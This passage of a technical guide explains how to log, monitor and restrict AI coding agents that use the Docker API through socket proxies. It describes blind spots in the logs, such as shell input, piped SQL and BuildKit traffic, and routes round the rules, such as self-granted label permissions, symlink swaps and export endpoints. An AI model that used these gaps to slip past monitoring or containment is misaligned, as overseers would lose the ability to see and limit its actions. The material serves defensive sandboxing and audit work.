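  "previous_hash": "b81c..."
}
{
  "entry": 2084, "call": 1042, "event": "response",
  "time": "2026-12-04T09:14:06.519Z",
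  "status": 201,
  "body": {"Id": "7c1e9b04...", "Warnings": []},
  "object_id": "7c1e9b04...",
  "image_digest": "sha256:4f0b...",
  "previous_hash": "2d97..."
}
```

| Field | Question it answers later |
|---|---|
| Times of request and response | In what order did things happen, and was the call still open when something else changed? |
| Session | Which agent sent the call? |
| Tool call | Which step of the agent's work led to it? |
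| Method, full path and query | What did the agent ask for, on which object and with which options? |
| Request body | What settings would someone need to recreate the object? |
| Decision | Did the proxy forward, alter or refuse the call? |
| Status and response body | Did the call take effect, and on which objects? |
| Object ID | Which other calls concerned the same object? |
| Image digest | Exactly which image did the container start from? |
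| Previous hash | Has anyone changed or removed an entry? |

If the proxy alters a request, the record should contain both versions. Otherwise someone may blame the agent for a setting that the proxy added.

**Object ID.** A client can refer to a container by name, so a call such as `DELETE /containers/tests` may not contain the ID, and another container can take the name later. The proxy should look up the ID before forwarding the deletion, because the daemon can't supply it afterwards. Ordinary volumes have no ID apart from their name, so the record should include the volume's creation time instead.

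**Image digest.** A digest is a hash of the image's content, so it always refers to the same image, while a tag such as `ubuntu:24.04` may point to a different one next month. Since API version 1.48, the details of a container can include the digest of the image it started from, but Docker fills in this field only if the daemon has an image store that supports multi-platform images. On other daemons, the proxy can inspect the image and record its ID and any registry digests. If the agent built the image locally, the digest identifies it but doesn't help anyone recover it, and there may be no other copy.

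**Tool call.** Agent frameworks usually give each tool call an ID in the transcript. Docker's command-line client can send that ID in an HTTP header, using the experimental environment variable `DOCKER_CUSTOM_HEADERS`. The framework could set the variable to `X-Tool-Call=call_0187` for one shell command, and the proxy could copy the header into the log. Programs that call the API without Docker's client probably ignore the variable. Someone has to match their calls to the transcript by time, which is unreliable when several commands run at once. An agent can also send a false ID. The session name is more trustworthy because the proxy takes it from the endpoint that received the call.

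For most read-only calls, it is enough to record the request and status. Some responses, such as container logs or live statistics, can go on indefinitely. Responses to `inspect` are worth keeping, though, because they may preserve the settings of an object that the agent later deletes.

The HTTP method is only a rough guide to which calls are mutating. For example, `wait` is a POST request that changes nothing. Classifying each endpoint in the API specification is more reliable. The OpenAPI 3.2 version of the specification is the better choice for automating this, because Docker will not publish separate Swagger 2.0 copies for future API versions.

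### What existing proxies log

Developers wrote the established proxies mainly to filter requests, and their logs are too thin for reconstruction. Tecnativa's *Docker Socket Proxy* (2017) consists of HAProxy, a widely used proxy server, and a small configuration file. HAProxy's standard access line for the create request would look roughly like this:

```
172.20.0.3:41312 [04/Dec/2026:09:14:06.480] dockerfrontend
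  dockerbackend/dockersocket 0/0/0/39/39 201 312 - - ----
  1/1/0/0/0 0/0 "POST /v1.54/containers/create?name=tests HTTP/1.1"
```

The line (wrapped here) includes the client's address, the time, how long each stage took in milliseconds, the status and the size of the response. It doesn't include the request or response body. HAProxy logs ordinary traffic at the `info` level, which is the default for Tecnativa's `LOG_LEVEL` setting. Raising the setting to `warning` to make the proxy quieter would also remove the record of successful calls.

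The documentation of wollomatic's *socket-proxy* (2023) recommends the debug log level for finding out which requests a client makes. The default level is "info". The `-logjson` option produces JSON output, which is easier to search. The example configuration for session `s42` uses the debug level and JSON output. Its log would show that the agent created a container but not which directory it mounted, because the documentation describes no option for recording request bodies. A reader could use the log to notice an unexpected deletion, but not to rebuild what the agent deleted.

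*Docker Proxy* (2026), a tool by the developer Matir, comes closest to producing the record described here. It can log the structure of requests and responses, writes its audit log as JSON Lines (one JSON object per line), and can deny requests under a configurable policy. However, it is alpha software, and its documentation includes a warning not to rely on it for anything.

| Tool | Record of each call | Main limitation for reconstruction |
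|---|---|---|
| Tecnativa | HAProxy access line with path and status | No bodies |
| wollomatic | Requests at debug level, optionally as JSON | No documented way to record bodies |
| *Docker Proxy* | Request and response structures as JSON Lines | Alpha software, with a limit on how much it records |
| Podman's own service | Additional information on each call at "info" level | No agent session or tool call |

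An administrator who needs to record bodies now will probably have to write a small recording proxy. It can sit between the agent and an established filtering proxy, so that it also records refused calls and leaves the filtering to better-tested code. The filter then receives every call from the recorder's address, so rules that differ between agents require a separate pair of proxies for each session.

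### Secrets, redaction and replay

Logging request bodies also records passwords. In the example command, `-e DB_PASSWORD` has no value, so the client copies the value from its own environment into the request, even though the password never appears on the agent's command line. The client also adds proxy settings from its configuration file to the container's environment, as Docker's client code shows. The address of a company's web proxy sometimes includes a username and password.

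The `X-Registry-Auth` header contains a registry username and password, or a token, in base64url encoding, which anyone can decode. Builds can send credentials for several registries in the `X-Registry-Config` header. Build arguments are part of the query string, so even a log without bodies may contain secrets. Docker says these arguments are not meant for secret values, but an agent may use them that way. Responses to `inspect` may also contain secrets, since they include environment variables.

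Redacting only variables with names such as `PASSWORD` or `TOKEN` misses too many secrets. For example, the value of `DATABASE_URL` often contains a password. It is safer to redact every value except those of variables known to be harmless, such as `CI` or `LANG`. Passwords can also appear in a container's command, where no general rule will find them all.

Redaction makes it harder to replay a call. If someone replays the example request without restoring the password, the tests will try to log in to the database with `REDACTED-5e1f`. Worse, a new database container might accept that text as its administrator password. A replay tool should stop at a redacted value and prompt for the real one.

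Registry credentials cause little conflict, because a replay can use the administrator's current ones. The proxy can drop both headers from the log and keep only the registry's address. Environment variables are harder. The proxy can replace each value with a keyed hash, a fingerprint that depends on a secret key. This shows whether two calls used the same password and lets someone with the key check a guess, but it doesn't reveal the password. An ordinary hash would be weaker, because an attacker could hash millions of likely passwords and compare the results.

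If exact replay matters, the proxy can also encrypt the original body with a public key and store it separately. The private key stays on another machine, so someone who breaks into the proxy can't decrypt old entries. But somebody has to look after the private key, and losing it makes all the stored bodies useless.

A simpler solution is to keep secrets out of the API. The administrator can put the database password in a file, and the agent's containers can receive it through a read-only bind mount, so the log contains only the file's path. This works well for services that the administrator sets up in advance, though an agent may still print the file or copy its contents into an environment variable.

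For most setups, it is probably enough to omit the registry headers from the log, replace environment values with keyed hashes, and store encrypted originals only if someone expects to replay calls exactly. The proxy must always redact its log entry before writing it and forward the original request unchanged.

### Large bodies

Most JSON bodies are a few kilobytes long, but some calls carry whole archives. `docker cp` sends files to a container as a tar archive, `docker load` sends an image, and a classic build sends its build context, the directory of files available to the Dockerfile. BuildKit, the newer build system, transfers files over an upgraded connection, and a proxy can't easily split that traffic into separate files. Pulled images don't add to the log because they don't pass through the proxy.

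The proxy can hash an archive as it passes through, without holding it all in memory. The 32-byte hash can later confirm whether a particular archive is the one the agent sent, but it can't restore the archive. If the agent has since changed or deleted the original files, recovering what it sent requires a stored copy.

A reasonable policy is to hash every archive and store those below a size limit under their hash, so that identical archives take up space only once. These figures are illustrative. They assume ten agents, each making 2,000 calls a day with an average of 3 kB per call for both entries, and sending 40 archives of 25 MB each:

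| Stored data | Per day | Per 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Log entries with JSON bodies and hashes | 60 MB | 1.8 GB |
| Every archive | 10 GB | 300 GB |
| Archives, if three out of four are repeats | 2.5 GB | 75 GB |

Under these assumptions, a year of entries takes up about 22 GB, which is small enough to keep. The archives could have a much shorter retention period, such as a week. They may also contain secrets, for instance in an `.env` file, and redacting the JSON doesn't remove those. The proxy should therefore encrypt the archives too, or at least store them where fewer people have access.

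### Keeping the log intact

On Linux, `chattr +a` makes a log file append-only on common filesystems, so programs can add to it but can't change or shorten it. This stops a proxy with a bug, or an attacker who controls only the proxy's unprivileged account, from rewriting old entries, but root can remove the setting. To protect entries from an attacker with root access, they have to be sent to another machine as the proxy writes them. That machine should accept new entries from the proxy but refuse requests to edit or delete old ones.

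Hash chaining makes changes detectable. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, and the proxy then calculates the new entry's own hash from the whole text:

```
hash(n) = SHA-256( entry n, including hash(n-1) )
```

Each log entry stores the hash of the previous one. If someone changes entry 2083, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 2084. Deleting an entry from the middle also breaks the chain.

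A hash chain alone doesn't help against an attacker who can rewrite the file, because the attacker can recalculate every hash after the change. The attacker can also cut off the end of the log, which leaves a shorter but valid chain. The proxy should therefore send its latest hash to another machine regularly, perhaps once a minute. If an attacker then rewrites the file, only changes to entries added since the last hash was sent can go undetected.

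The chain can also make legitimate deletion harder, such as removing a password that redaction missed. Storing bodies and archives in separate encrypted files, with only their hashes in the chain, lets the administrator delete a file without breaking the chain. The remaining entry still shows that the call took place. When old entries expire, the administrator can delete whole log files and keep the last hash of each as the starting point for checking the next.

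A valid chain shows that nobody has altered the entries since the proxy wrote them, but not that the proxy recorded each call correctly. A client that reached the daemon by another route would also leave no gap in the chain.

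## Effects that the request log does not show

Even if every call passes through the proxy and the log includes every request and response body, the log omits much of what an agent causes. Many API calls only start something, such as a shell, a build or a program that runs for hours. The activity that follows either crosses the socket in a format that an HTTP logger can't parse or doesn't cross it at all.

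### Shells and other upgraded connections

A program's input and output can flow in both directions at once for as long as the program runs. This doesn't fit the usual HTTP pattern of one request followed by one response, so Docker turns the connection into something else. To attach to a container, the client sends a request like this:

```
POST /v1.54/containers/7c1e9b04/attach?stream=1&stdin=1&stdout=1 HTTP/1.1
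Upgrade: tcp
Connection: Upgrade
```

When a client attaches to a container, the daemon responds with `101 UPGRADED`, a few headers and a blank line. After that the connection carries raw bytes, so there are no more methods, paths or status codes to log. According to Docker's *Attach to a container*, the client may leave out the two upgrade headers, which are a hint to proxies. The daemon then responds with status 200 and starts the same raw stream. A recorder should therefore recognise these calls by their paths and not only by the status 101.

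`docker exec` works in a similar way. If an agent opens a shell in a database container with `docker exec -it db bash`, the log might contain these lines (shortened):

```
POST /v1.54/containers/db/exec   {"Tty":true,"AttachStdin":true,"Cmd":["bash"]}  201 Id=e41f
POST /v1.54/exec/e41f/start      {"Detach":false,"Tty":true}                     101
POST /v1.54/exec/e41f/resize?h=40&w=120                                          200
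GET  /v1.54/exec/e41f/json                                                       200 ExitCode=0
```

The log entries for an interactive `docker exec` session show that the agent ran `bash`, how long the connection stayed open and how the shell exited. They do not include commands the agent typed in the shell, such as `rm -rf /var/lib/postgresql/data`.

Coding agents more often run single commands, and the exec request may then contain everything that runs. With `docker exec db psql -c 'DROP TABLE users'`, the SQL statement is in the request body. But an agent can also put the statement in a file and run `docker exec -i db psql < cleanup.sql`, which avoids problems with quotation marks. The log then shows only `psql`, because the SQL travels through the raw stream. An agent can easily do this without meaning to hide anything, so the gap matters even to an administrator who isn't worried about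 attacks.

`docker logs` returns the output of a container's main process, but not that of commands started with `docker exec`. Unless the proxy records the exec stream, the output of those commands remains only in the agent's transcript, and only if the agent displayed it there.

### Recording the stream

A proxy can record a raw stream without parsing it. Docs.rs' *arcbox-docker 0.4.9* documents a proxy function that joins the two connections after the 101 response and copies bytes both ways. A recorder would do the same and also save each chunk with its time and direction.

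To make the recording readable, someone has to undo Docker's framing. When the container or exec command has no terminal, the daemon combines normal output (stdout) and error output (stderr) in one stream, and puts an 8-byte header before each piece. For the output `hello` and a line break, the bytes are:

```
01 00 00 00   00 00 00 06   68 65 6c 6c 6f 0a
stdout        6 bytes       h  e  l  l  o  \n
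```

Each frame starts with an eight-byte header. The first byte gives the type: 0 for input, 1 for stdout and 2 for stderr. Three zero bytes follow, then the length of the data as a 32-bit number with the most significant byte first. A decoder reads the header, reads as many more bytes as the length indicates, and repeats. A single network read may end in the middle of a frame, so the decoder has to keep the incomplete part until the rest arrives.

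With a terminal (`-t`), the output has no frames, and stdout and stderr are mixed together. The response's `Content-Type` header normally shows whether the output has frames (`multiplexed-stream`) or not (`raw-stream`). If the header is missing, the recorder can check the `Tty` setting in the earlier create request. The client's input never has frames.

Terminal input is hard to read because it consists of keystrokes, including backspaces and arrow keys, and lacks the part of a file name that the Tab key fills in. The output is clearer because the terminal normally echoes the finished command line. It also omits most passwords, which programs usually read with the echo turned off. However, a hostile agent can turn off the echo too, and a file piped into `psql` is not echoed at all. It is therefore best to record both input and output, and to encrypt the input, as with archives and original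 request bodies.

The recorder also has to pass on the end of the input. After sending `cleanup.sql`, the client closes the connection for writing but continues to read. If the proxy doesn't forward this close, `psql` waits for more input and the agent's command hangs. If the proxy closes both directions, the agent loses the output.

Docker also offers a version of attach that uses WebSocket, a protocol for two-way connections from web pages. Bodine's *Adds docs for /containers/(id)/attach/ws api endpoint* shows that this version uses a GET request, which can include `stdin=1`. A client can therefore use it to send commands to a container, and a logger that treats all GET requests as reads would misclassify it. WebSocket also frames data in its own way and masks what the client sends, so the recorder needs a separate decoder.

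### Image builds

In a classic build, a proxy can save the archive, which includes the Dockerfile. BuildKit, now Docker's default builder, instead uses gRPC, which lets one program call functions in another. gRPC sends its messages over HTTP/2, usually in a binary format called Protocol Buffers.

A build typically needs two upgraded connections. The client calls BuildKit in the daemon through `POST /grpc` to start the build and follow its progress. According to Docker's *Initialize interactive session*, the client exposes gRPC services on the `POST /session` connection, and the daemon calls them. BuildKit uses these services to fetch source files, registry credentials and build secrets when it needs them.

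Both requests use the header `Upgrade: h2c` to switch to unencrypted HTTP/2. A logger that reads JSON bodies records two POST requests with status 101 and no useful body, followed by binary data that it can't parse. That data contains the Dockerfile, the build arguments and the name of the new image.

The headers of the session request are still readable. They include the session's ID and name, as Debian's copy of BuildKit's *session.go* shows, and can also list the functions that the client offers. The Rust client library *buildkit-client 0.1.4*, on Docs.rs, lists eight, including functions for transferring files, supplying registry credentials and returning secrets. A reader of the log can tell that the client could provide secrets, but not whether the build requested any.

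A proxy that understands HTTP/2 can read the name of each gRPC call, which appears as a path such as `/moby.buildkit.v1.Control/Solve` for the call that starts a build. It has to follow each connection from the start, because HTTP/2 compresses headers using information from earlier ones. To read the messages too, the proxy needs BuildKit's Protocol Buffers definitions, which are public and already used by client libraries such as *bollard 0.21.0* (Docs.rs). The decoded `Solve` message contains the build arguments and other options, but the Dockerfile normally arrives through the session's file transfer.

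Even a perfect decoder may not recover all the source files from one build, because BuildKit keeps files from earlier builds and asks the client only for those that are new or have changed. Recovering the full context would then mean combining recordings from several builds. The decoder must also discard the replies to requests for secrets, or the secrets will end up in the log in readable form.

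This is probably too much work for most set-ups. It is easier to save a copy of the project directory before each build and query the daemon about the result. The daemon keeps a history of builds, which includes the traces that clients send, according to a comment in Debian's *grpc.go*. Since API version 1.46, the daemon also reports an event for every new image, even one without a tag. Version 1.55 added `GET /images/{name}/attestations`, which, according to Docker, returns the statements attached to an image. A provenance statement, if the build attached one, may identify the base images and the source.

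An administrator can also set `DOCKER_BUILDKIT=0` in the agent's environment to restore the classic builder and its readable archive. But some Dockerfiles depend on BuildKit features such as `RUN --mount`, and Docker's documentation refers to the classic builder's eventual removal. The agent can also change the variable.

The request log doesn't show what build steps do, whichever builder runs them. A `RUN` instruction can download a script from the internet and execute it without any further API call. BuildKit also fetches missing base images itself, so there is no separate request to pull them.

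Docker's build client, Buildx, can run BuildKit in a separate container. It connects by running `buildctl dial-stdio` in that container through `docker exec`. The proxy receives an ordinary exec request, followed by a raw stream that carries the gRPC traffic inside Docker's frames. A decoder that handles only `/grpc` and `/session` would miss the whole build.

The HTTP `Upgrade` header applies only between two neighbouring programs, so a general-purpose proxy may remove it before forwarding a request. Removing it breaks builds. Debian's *grpc_routes.go* shows that the daemon rejects a `/grpc` request that lacks the header or names a protocol other than `h2c`. The client then reports an error like the one in Sullivan S.'s *fix*, a commit message about a broken build, which quotes "unable to upgrade to h2c, received 404". Here 404 is the status that the client received instead of 101. A 403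 would suggest that a filter had refused the call.

If the proxy drops the `Upgrade` header from a `docker exec` request, the daemon still accepts the request but responds with 200. Docker's client expects 101 and reports an error, even though the command may already be running. An agent that sees the error will probably try again, so a command such as a database migration could run twice.

The endpoints are also changing. In January 2026, Docker Engine 29.2.0 began to accept gRPC directly on the socket, and Docker has deprecated `/grpc` and `/session` since API version 1.53. A direct connection uses HTTP/2 from its first byte, so a proxy limited to HTTP/1.1 can't forward it. A proxy that supports HTTP/2 can log the name of each gRPC call without first unpacking an upgraded connection, but it still needs the definitions to read the messages.

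Podman avoids most of this. It builds images with a different tool, Buildah, and its remote client sends the build context as an archive in an ordinary request.

### What programs do inside containers

For the test run in session `s42`, the log contains the bind mount `/srv/agent/s42:/work` and the command `./run-tests.sh`. Suppose a bug in the script's clean-up step deletes the project's `.git` directory. The kernel deletes the files without involving the daemon, so the log looks the same as it would if the script had changed nothing.

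The create request sets an upper limit on the damage. It shows which host directories and named volumes the container could write to, but not whether or when it did, or what they held before. If a container runs for a week, a single log entry may be the only record of millions of writes.

A read-only mount in the log is good but not conclusive evidence that the container did not change the directory. In November 2026, Docker Engine 29.10.1 fixed a flaw involving `docker cp`. According to Docker, a program inside a container could make a read-only bind mount writable while the command copied files in, and the copied files could then change the host directory behind the mount.

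The daemon's `GET /containers/{id}/changes` endpoint returns the path of each file that the container has added, modified or deleted in its writable layer. It doesn't return the files' contents, and it doesn't cover bind mounts or volumes. The proxy would have to call it before the container is removed.

To record writes to a bind mount, the administrator needs a tool on the host, such as the Linux audit system or a filesystem that takes regular snapshots. An audit tool can often link a write to the request that created the container, because Linux puts a container's processes in a control group and Docker normally includes the container's ID in the group's name. If the tool records the control group with each write, the administrator can look up the ID in the proxy's log.

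A container with Docker's default network settings can upload files, push commits or delete data through a cloud provider's API, and these requests leave even fewer traces. The log shows which network the container joined and which ports it published. It may also show which credentials the container received, though only as hashes if the proxy redacts them. A firewall or web proxy can record the destinations, but usually not what the program sent if the traffic is encrypted.

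An agent can send database commands through the Docker socket or bypass it. A program that connects to port 5432 of a PostgreSQL container can run `DROP TABLE users` without making a Docker API call. The same statement can also arrive through an exec request or a raw stream, so the database's own log is the best place to look for it. With `log_statement = 'mod'`, PostgreSQL logs statements that change data or tables, whichever route they took. This log, like the proxy's, should be stored outside any container that the agent can delete.

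### What the daemon does by itself

Some requests contain instructions that the daemon carries out later, perhaps after the agent's session has ended. The daemon's event stream records many of these actions, but Docker notes that it can replay only the last 256 events, so a collector has to stay connected.

With `docker run --rm`, the create request contains `"AutoRemove": true`. When the container stops, the daemon deletes it together with its writable layer and anonymous volumes, so the log contains no DELETE request for it. The setting doesn't guarantee that the deletion took place, because before version 29.1.3 a bug could leave such containers in a "dead" state when the daemon shut down.

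**Restart policies.** A container can have a policy of restarting always, only after an error, or always unless someone stopped it manually. According to Docker, the daemon waits 100 milliseconds before the first restart and doubles the delay each time. If a program fails immediately, ten restarts therefore involve

```
0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 + ... + 51.2 = 102.3 seconds
```

of waiting. The program has run 11 times in under two minutes, but the log contains one call to `start`. This is harmless for most web servers. It can do real damage if the program adds rows to a database or sends emails before it fails. A later call to `/containers/{id}/update` can change the policy, so the create request alone may be out of date.

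**Health checks.** The daemon can run a command inside a container at regular intervals to test whether the program still works. Docker's default interval is 30 seconds, or about 2,880 runs a day. The create request may contain the command, but if the command comes from the image, the request doesn't include it. Health checks usually only read, but an agent can write one that changes files.

If the host path in a `-v` option doesn't exist, the daemon creates it as an empty directory, so a misspelled path can leave a new directory on the host that the response doesn't mention. The daemon also deletes old build cache according to its own rules. In Swarm mode, Docker's clustering feature, one request to create a service makes the daemon start containers and replace those that fail, with no separate create request for each.

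Docker Engine 29.10.0, from November 2026, added experimental support for jobs that the daemon runs once or on a schedule. A job could start long after the agent's session and its proxy socket have closed. The feature is off unless an administrator enables the extension `org.mobyproject.jobs.v0`, and it should probably stay off on an agent's daemon.

Podman handles some of these tasks outside its API service, so they can happen while the service isn't running. A small monitor process for each container triggers removal or a restart when the container exits, and systemd timers run the health checks.

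### Visibility by type of action

This table assumes that the proxy records complete JSON bodies and inspects new containers, but doesn't record raw streams.

| Action | Visibility in the log | What is missing | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create, rename or delete a container, volume or network through the API | Seen in full | The data inside a deleted object | A copy made beforehand |
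| Pull an image | Seen in full | The image's contents | The registry, using the digest |
| Run one command with `docker exec` | Seen in part | Its output and effects, and the contents of any script it runs | Stream recording, agent's transcript |
| Type in a shell or pipe a file into a command | Not seen, apart from the starting command | All input and output | Stream recording |
| Copy files with `docker cp` | Seen in part | The files, unless the proxy stores the archive | Archive store |
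| Build with the classic builder | Seen in part | Downloads and other effects of build steps; source files, unless the proxy stores the archive | Archive store, network log |
| Build with BuildKit | Seen in part | Dockerfile, arguments, source files and build steps | Build history, copy of the project |
| Write to a bind mount or volume | Not seen, apart from the mount | Every write | Host audit log, snapshots |
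| Send network requests from a container | Not seen | Destinations and contents | Firewall or web proxy log |
| Run database commands over the network | Not seen | Every statement | Database log |
| Remove a container automatically | Seen in part | Whether and when it happened | Event stream |
| Restart a container under its policy | Seen in part | Number and times of restarts | Event stream |
| Run health checks | Seen in part | Each run and its result | Event stream, container inspection |
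| Clean up the build cache automatically | Not seen | What the daemon deleted | Disk usage before and after |

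## Writing rules that deny or limit requests

To stop an agent from typing commands in the production database's container, the proxy has to refuse the exec request that would open the shell, because it can't block individual commands afterwards. The simplest rules depend only on a request's method and path. Stricter ones also depend on the body or on who created the object the request concerns.

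### Method and path

Tecnativa's proxy has an on/off variable for each section of the API. For example, `CONTAINERS=1` allows requests to paths that begin with `/containers`, and `CONTAINERS=0` denies them. By default, only `EVENTS`, `PING` and `VERSION` are on. The proxy answers any other request with status 403, and the Docker client prints "Request forbidden by administrative rules."

The `POST` variable applies to all sections and is off by default, which limits clients to GET and HEAD requests. It also controls deletions, according to Watchtower's *Required Docker capabilities*, a guide to running the container updater behind such a proxy. Creating a container therefore requires both `CONTAINERS=1` and `POST=1`, and these settings also let an agent delete any container on the daemon.

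LinuxServer.io's *linuxserver/socket-proxy* is a replacement for Tecnativa's proxy, with extra switches for single actions. With `ALLOW_RESTARTS=1`, an agent can restart a broken web server even while `POST` is off. The switch also permits stopping and killing, and applies to every container on the daemon. The default timeout of ten minutes could cut off the silent `wait` call during a long test run, but `TIMEOUT_CLIENT` and `TIMEOUT_SERVER` can change it.

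wollomatic's proxy takes a regular expression (a pattern for matching text) for each HTTP method, so it can be more precise. This rule lets an agent restart the container `web` and send no other POST request:

```
-allowPOST=/v1\.[0-9]+/containers/web/restart
```

The proxy adds `^` and `$` to each pattern, so the pattern must match the whole path. Without these anchors, a GET rule for `/version` would also match `/containers/version/export`. According to wollomatic's *1.12.0 preparation* (2026), administrators have been able to give several patterns for one method since May 2026, which makes long rule sets easier to read.

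wollomatic's *wollomatic/socket-proxy 1.11.0* introduced rules for individual client containers, which the administrator writes as labels on those containers. The labels grant access by themselves, even to a container that `-allowfrom` doesn't list. If an agent can create containers on the daemon where these labels count, and can attach them to the proxy's network, it could write its own permissions.

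### What a path rule lets through

A path rule that permits container creation also permits nearly every dangerous option, because the options are in the request body. On a rootful daemon, such a rule is equivalent to giving the agent root access to the host.

Read-only rules have a different weakness, because some GET requests return large amounts of data. `GET /containers/{id}/export` returns a container's filesystem as a tar archive. `GET /containers/{id}/archive` returns a chosen file or directory, and amf3 used it to download a directory of certificates from a container. The `archive` endpoint can also read from mounted volumes, so an agent with "read-only" access could copy a database's files.

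Broad patterns make this easy to overlook. The example that wollomatic's documentation gives for the web proxy Traefik permits GET requests to `containers/.*`. That covers both calls, as well as the WebSocket version of attach, through which a client can send input. A narrower pattern permits listing containers, inspecting them and reading their logs:

```
-allowGET=/v1\.[0-9]+/containers/(json|[^/]+/(json|logs))
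```

Here `[^/]+` matches one container name or ID, because it can't match a slash. In August 2026, LinuxServer.io added separate switches for export, archive, logs, file changes and process lists. All are off by default, so administrators upgrading from an older version should check that `docker logs` still works.

### Rules on the request body

Most of the dangerous settings are in the `HostConfig` part of the create request. Several concern namespaces, the kernel's separate views of resources such as the network or the process list.

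| Fields | What they can give a container | Rule for a test container |
|---|---|---|
| `Privileged` | Nearly all of root's powers over the kernel and devices | Refuse `true` |
| `NetworkMode`, `PidMode`, `IpcMode`, `UTSMode`, `UsernsMode`, `CgroupnsMode` | The host's namespaces or, in some cases, another container's | Refuse `host` and `container:...` |
| `Devices`, `DeviceRequests`, `DeviceCgroupRules` | Direct access to disks, graphics cards and other hardware | Refuse |
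| `CapAdd`, `SecurityOpt` | Individual powers of root, or weaker kernel protection | Refuse, except options that add protection |
| `Binds`, `Mounts`, `VolumesFrom` | Host files or other containers' data | Permit only the workspace |

CodesWhat's *sockguard*, a pre-release proxy, reads the body of each create request. By default, version 0.3 refuses requests for privileged mode, the host's network or any bind mount outside a list of permitted directories. Its documentation mentions no check on devices, added capabilities or the host's process namespace, which are also in the table.

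Other calls need body rules too. For example, an exec request has its own `Privileged` field. CodesWhat's version 0.3 doesn't read the bodies of exec or build requests, and it rejects a configuration that permits these requests unless the administrator sets `insecure_allow_body_blind_writes: true`. This is a sensible default because it keeps administrators from allowing uninspected requests by accident.

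The safest approach is to list the permitted fields and refuse the rest. Docker's daemon is written in Go, whose standard JSON decoder ignores case in field names. A rule that looks only for `Privileged` could therefore miss `privileged`, which the daemon would accept. With a list of permitted fields, the proxy would refuse the unfamiliar spelling.

The Docker client complicates this by sending many fields that the user never set, most of them with empty values. The proxy can accept an unlisted field if its value is the same as in a recorded normal request:

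```
for each field in HostConfig:
  Binds:       every source must be the workspace
  AutoRemove:  true or false
  any other:   same value as in the recorded request
```

A rule shouldn't treat all empty values the same way. For `MaskedPaths`, which hides sensitive kernel files from the container, `null` keeps Docker's default protection, but an empty list removes it.

### Checking mount sources

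A good rule is that the proxy should accept bind mounts only from paths that the agent can already write to, so that a mount gives the agent no access to new files. A user of the agent sandbox ai-jail proposed this rule, according to akitaonrails (2026) in *AI-Jail*. The remaining risk on a rootful daemon is that a container running as root could leave a program in the workspace that runs as root when someone starts it on the host. Mounting the workspace's filesystem with the `nosuid` option prevents this.

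wollomatic's `-allowbindmountfrom` option takes a list of directories and permits bind mounts from them and their subdirectories. It covers both of the syntaxes that Docker offers for a bind mount. It doesn't restrict named volumes, though, and Docker's standard volume driver has options that connect a named volume to any host directory. A strict policy also has to refuse driver options, both in `POST /volumes/create` and in the `Mounts` field of a create request.

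Symbolic links are harder to check, because a path inside the workspace can lead somewhere else. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes a careful method. OpenClaw is a personal AI assistant that can run its tools in containers, and it checks the host directories in its own configuration before it mounts them. Suppose that the permitted directory is `/srv/agent/s42`, that `cache` inside it is a link to `/home/dev`, and that someone asks for a mount of `/srv/agent/s42/cache/new`, which doesn't exist yet:

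1. OpenClaw normalises the path, which removes parts such as `..`.
2. It finds the deepest directory on the path that exists, `/srv/agent/s42/cache`.
3. It follows the link to `/home/dev` and adds the missing part, which gives `/home/dev/new`.
4. It compares this result with the permitted directories, after following any links in those too, and refuses the mount.

Before OpenClaw version 2026.2.24, a path with a missing last part could get past the check, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-27523* (2026). OpenClaw also blocks some sources, including `docker.sock`, `/etc`, and credential directories such as `~/.ssh`. Such a list is a useful second check if an administrator permits a broad directory by mistake. OpenClaw began blocking dangerous mounts and host networking only in version 2026.2.15, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-27002* (2026).

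A socket proxy can't always use this method. In the example setup for session `s42`, the proxy's container doesn't have the workspace mounted, so the proxy can compare paths only as text. Even if a proxy can follow links, the agent could replace a directory with a link after the proxy checks the path and before the daemon mounts it.

Permitting only the exact path `/srv/agent/s42`, without its subdirectories, avoids both problems. The agent can't replace that directory with a link because it can't write to `/srv/agent`. Links inside the workspace are harmless because a program in the container follows them within the container's own filesystem. However, a Compose file can no longer mount `./config` by itself. wollomatic's option always includes subdirectories, so the stricter rule needs a proxy with programmable rules.

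### A policy for running tests

Suppose that the agent in session `s42` only has to run tests in containers, read their output and remove them afterwards. The administrator has already pulled the Ubuntu image. In CodesWhat's syntax, a policy could look like this:

```yaml
request_body:
  container_create:
    allowed_bind_mounts:
      - /srv/agent/s42

ownership:
  owner: s42
  label_key: com.sockguard.owner

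rules:
  - match: { method: HEAD, path: "/_ping" }
    action: allow
  - match: { method: GET, path: "/_ping" }
    action: allow
  - match: { method: GET, path: "/containers/json" }
    action: allow
  - match: { method: GET, path: "/containers/*/json" }
    action: allow
  - match: { method: GET, path: "/containers/*/logs" }
    action: allow
  - match: { method: POST, path: "/containers/create" }
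    action: allow
  - match: { method: POST, path: "/containers/*/attach" }
    action: allow
  - match: { method: POST, path: "/containers/*/wait" }
    action: allow
  - match: { method: POST, path: "/containers/*/start" }
    action: allow
  - match: { method: POST, path: "/containers/*/kill" }
    action: allow
  - match: { method: DELETE, path: "/containers/*" }
    action: allow
  - match: { method: "*", path: "/**" }
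    action: deny
```

The proxy checks the rules in order and applies the first match. The paths in the rules have no version prefix. The rules allow `kill` so that the agent can interrupt tests that hang.

The agent first runs the tests with `-v /srv/agent/s42:/work`. A test then fails because a settings file is missing, and the agent tries to look for the file in the developer's home directory with `-v /home/dev:/work`. The proxy evaluates the two create requests as follows:

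| Step | Mount of `/srv/agent/s42` | Mount of `/home/dev` |
|---|---|---|
| Which rule matches first? | `POST /containers/create`, allow | `POST /containers/create`, allow |
| Does the body ask for privileged mode? | No | No |
| Does it ask for the host's network? | No | No |
| Is the mount source on the list? | Yes | No |
| Result | Adds the owner label and forwards the request | Returns 403 and forwards nothing |

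A proxy that checks only request paths would have forwarded both requests. With this policy, the agent never gets a container that can read the home directory.

By default, CodesWhat's proxy refuses requests with only a generic message, to avoid revealing its rules. The `verbose` setting adds the reason, but CodesWhat advises against using it in production. That advice is right for a hostile client, but an honest agent that gets no explanation will probably waste time on variations of the same request. A fixed sentence such as "Mounts must come from /srv/agent/s42" would show the agent what to change and reveal almost nothing it doesn't already know. js-murph's *Docker Socket Proxy* lets the administrator write a reason for each rule that refuses requests.

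The policy is strict about paths, but it has the gaps of version 0.3. An agent could still add capabilities, join the host's process namespace, or use the `Mounts` field to create a volume with driver options that point to a host directory. The damage should stay within `agentd`'s account with the rootless daemon from the example setup. The policy is not enough to contain a hostile agent if the daemon is rootful.

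### Ownership labels

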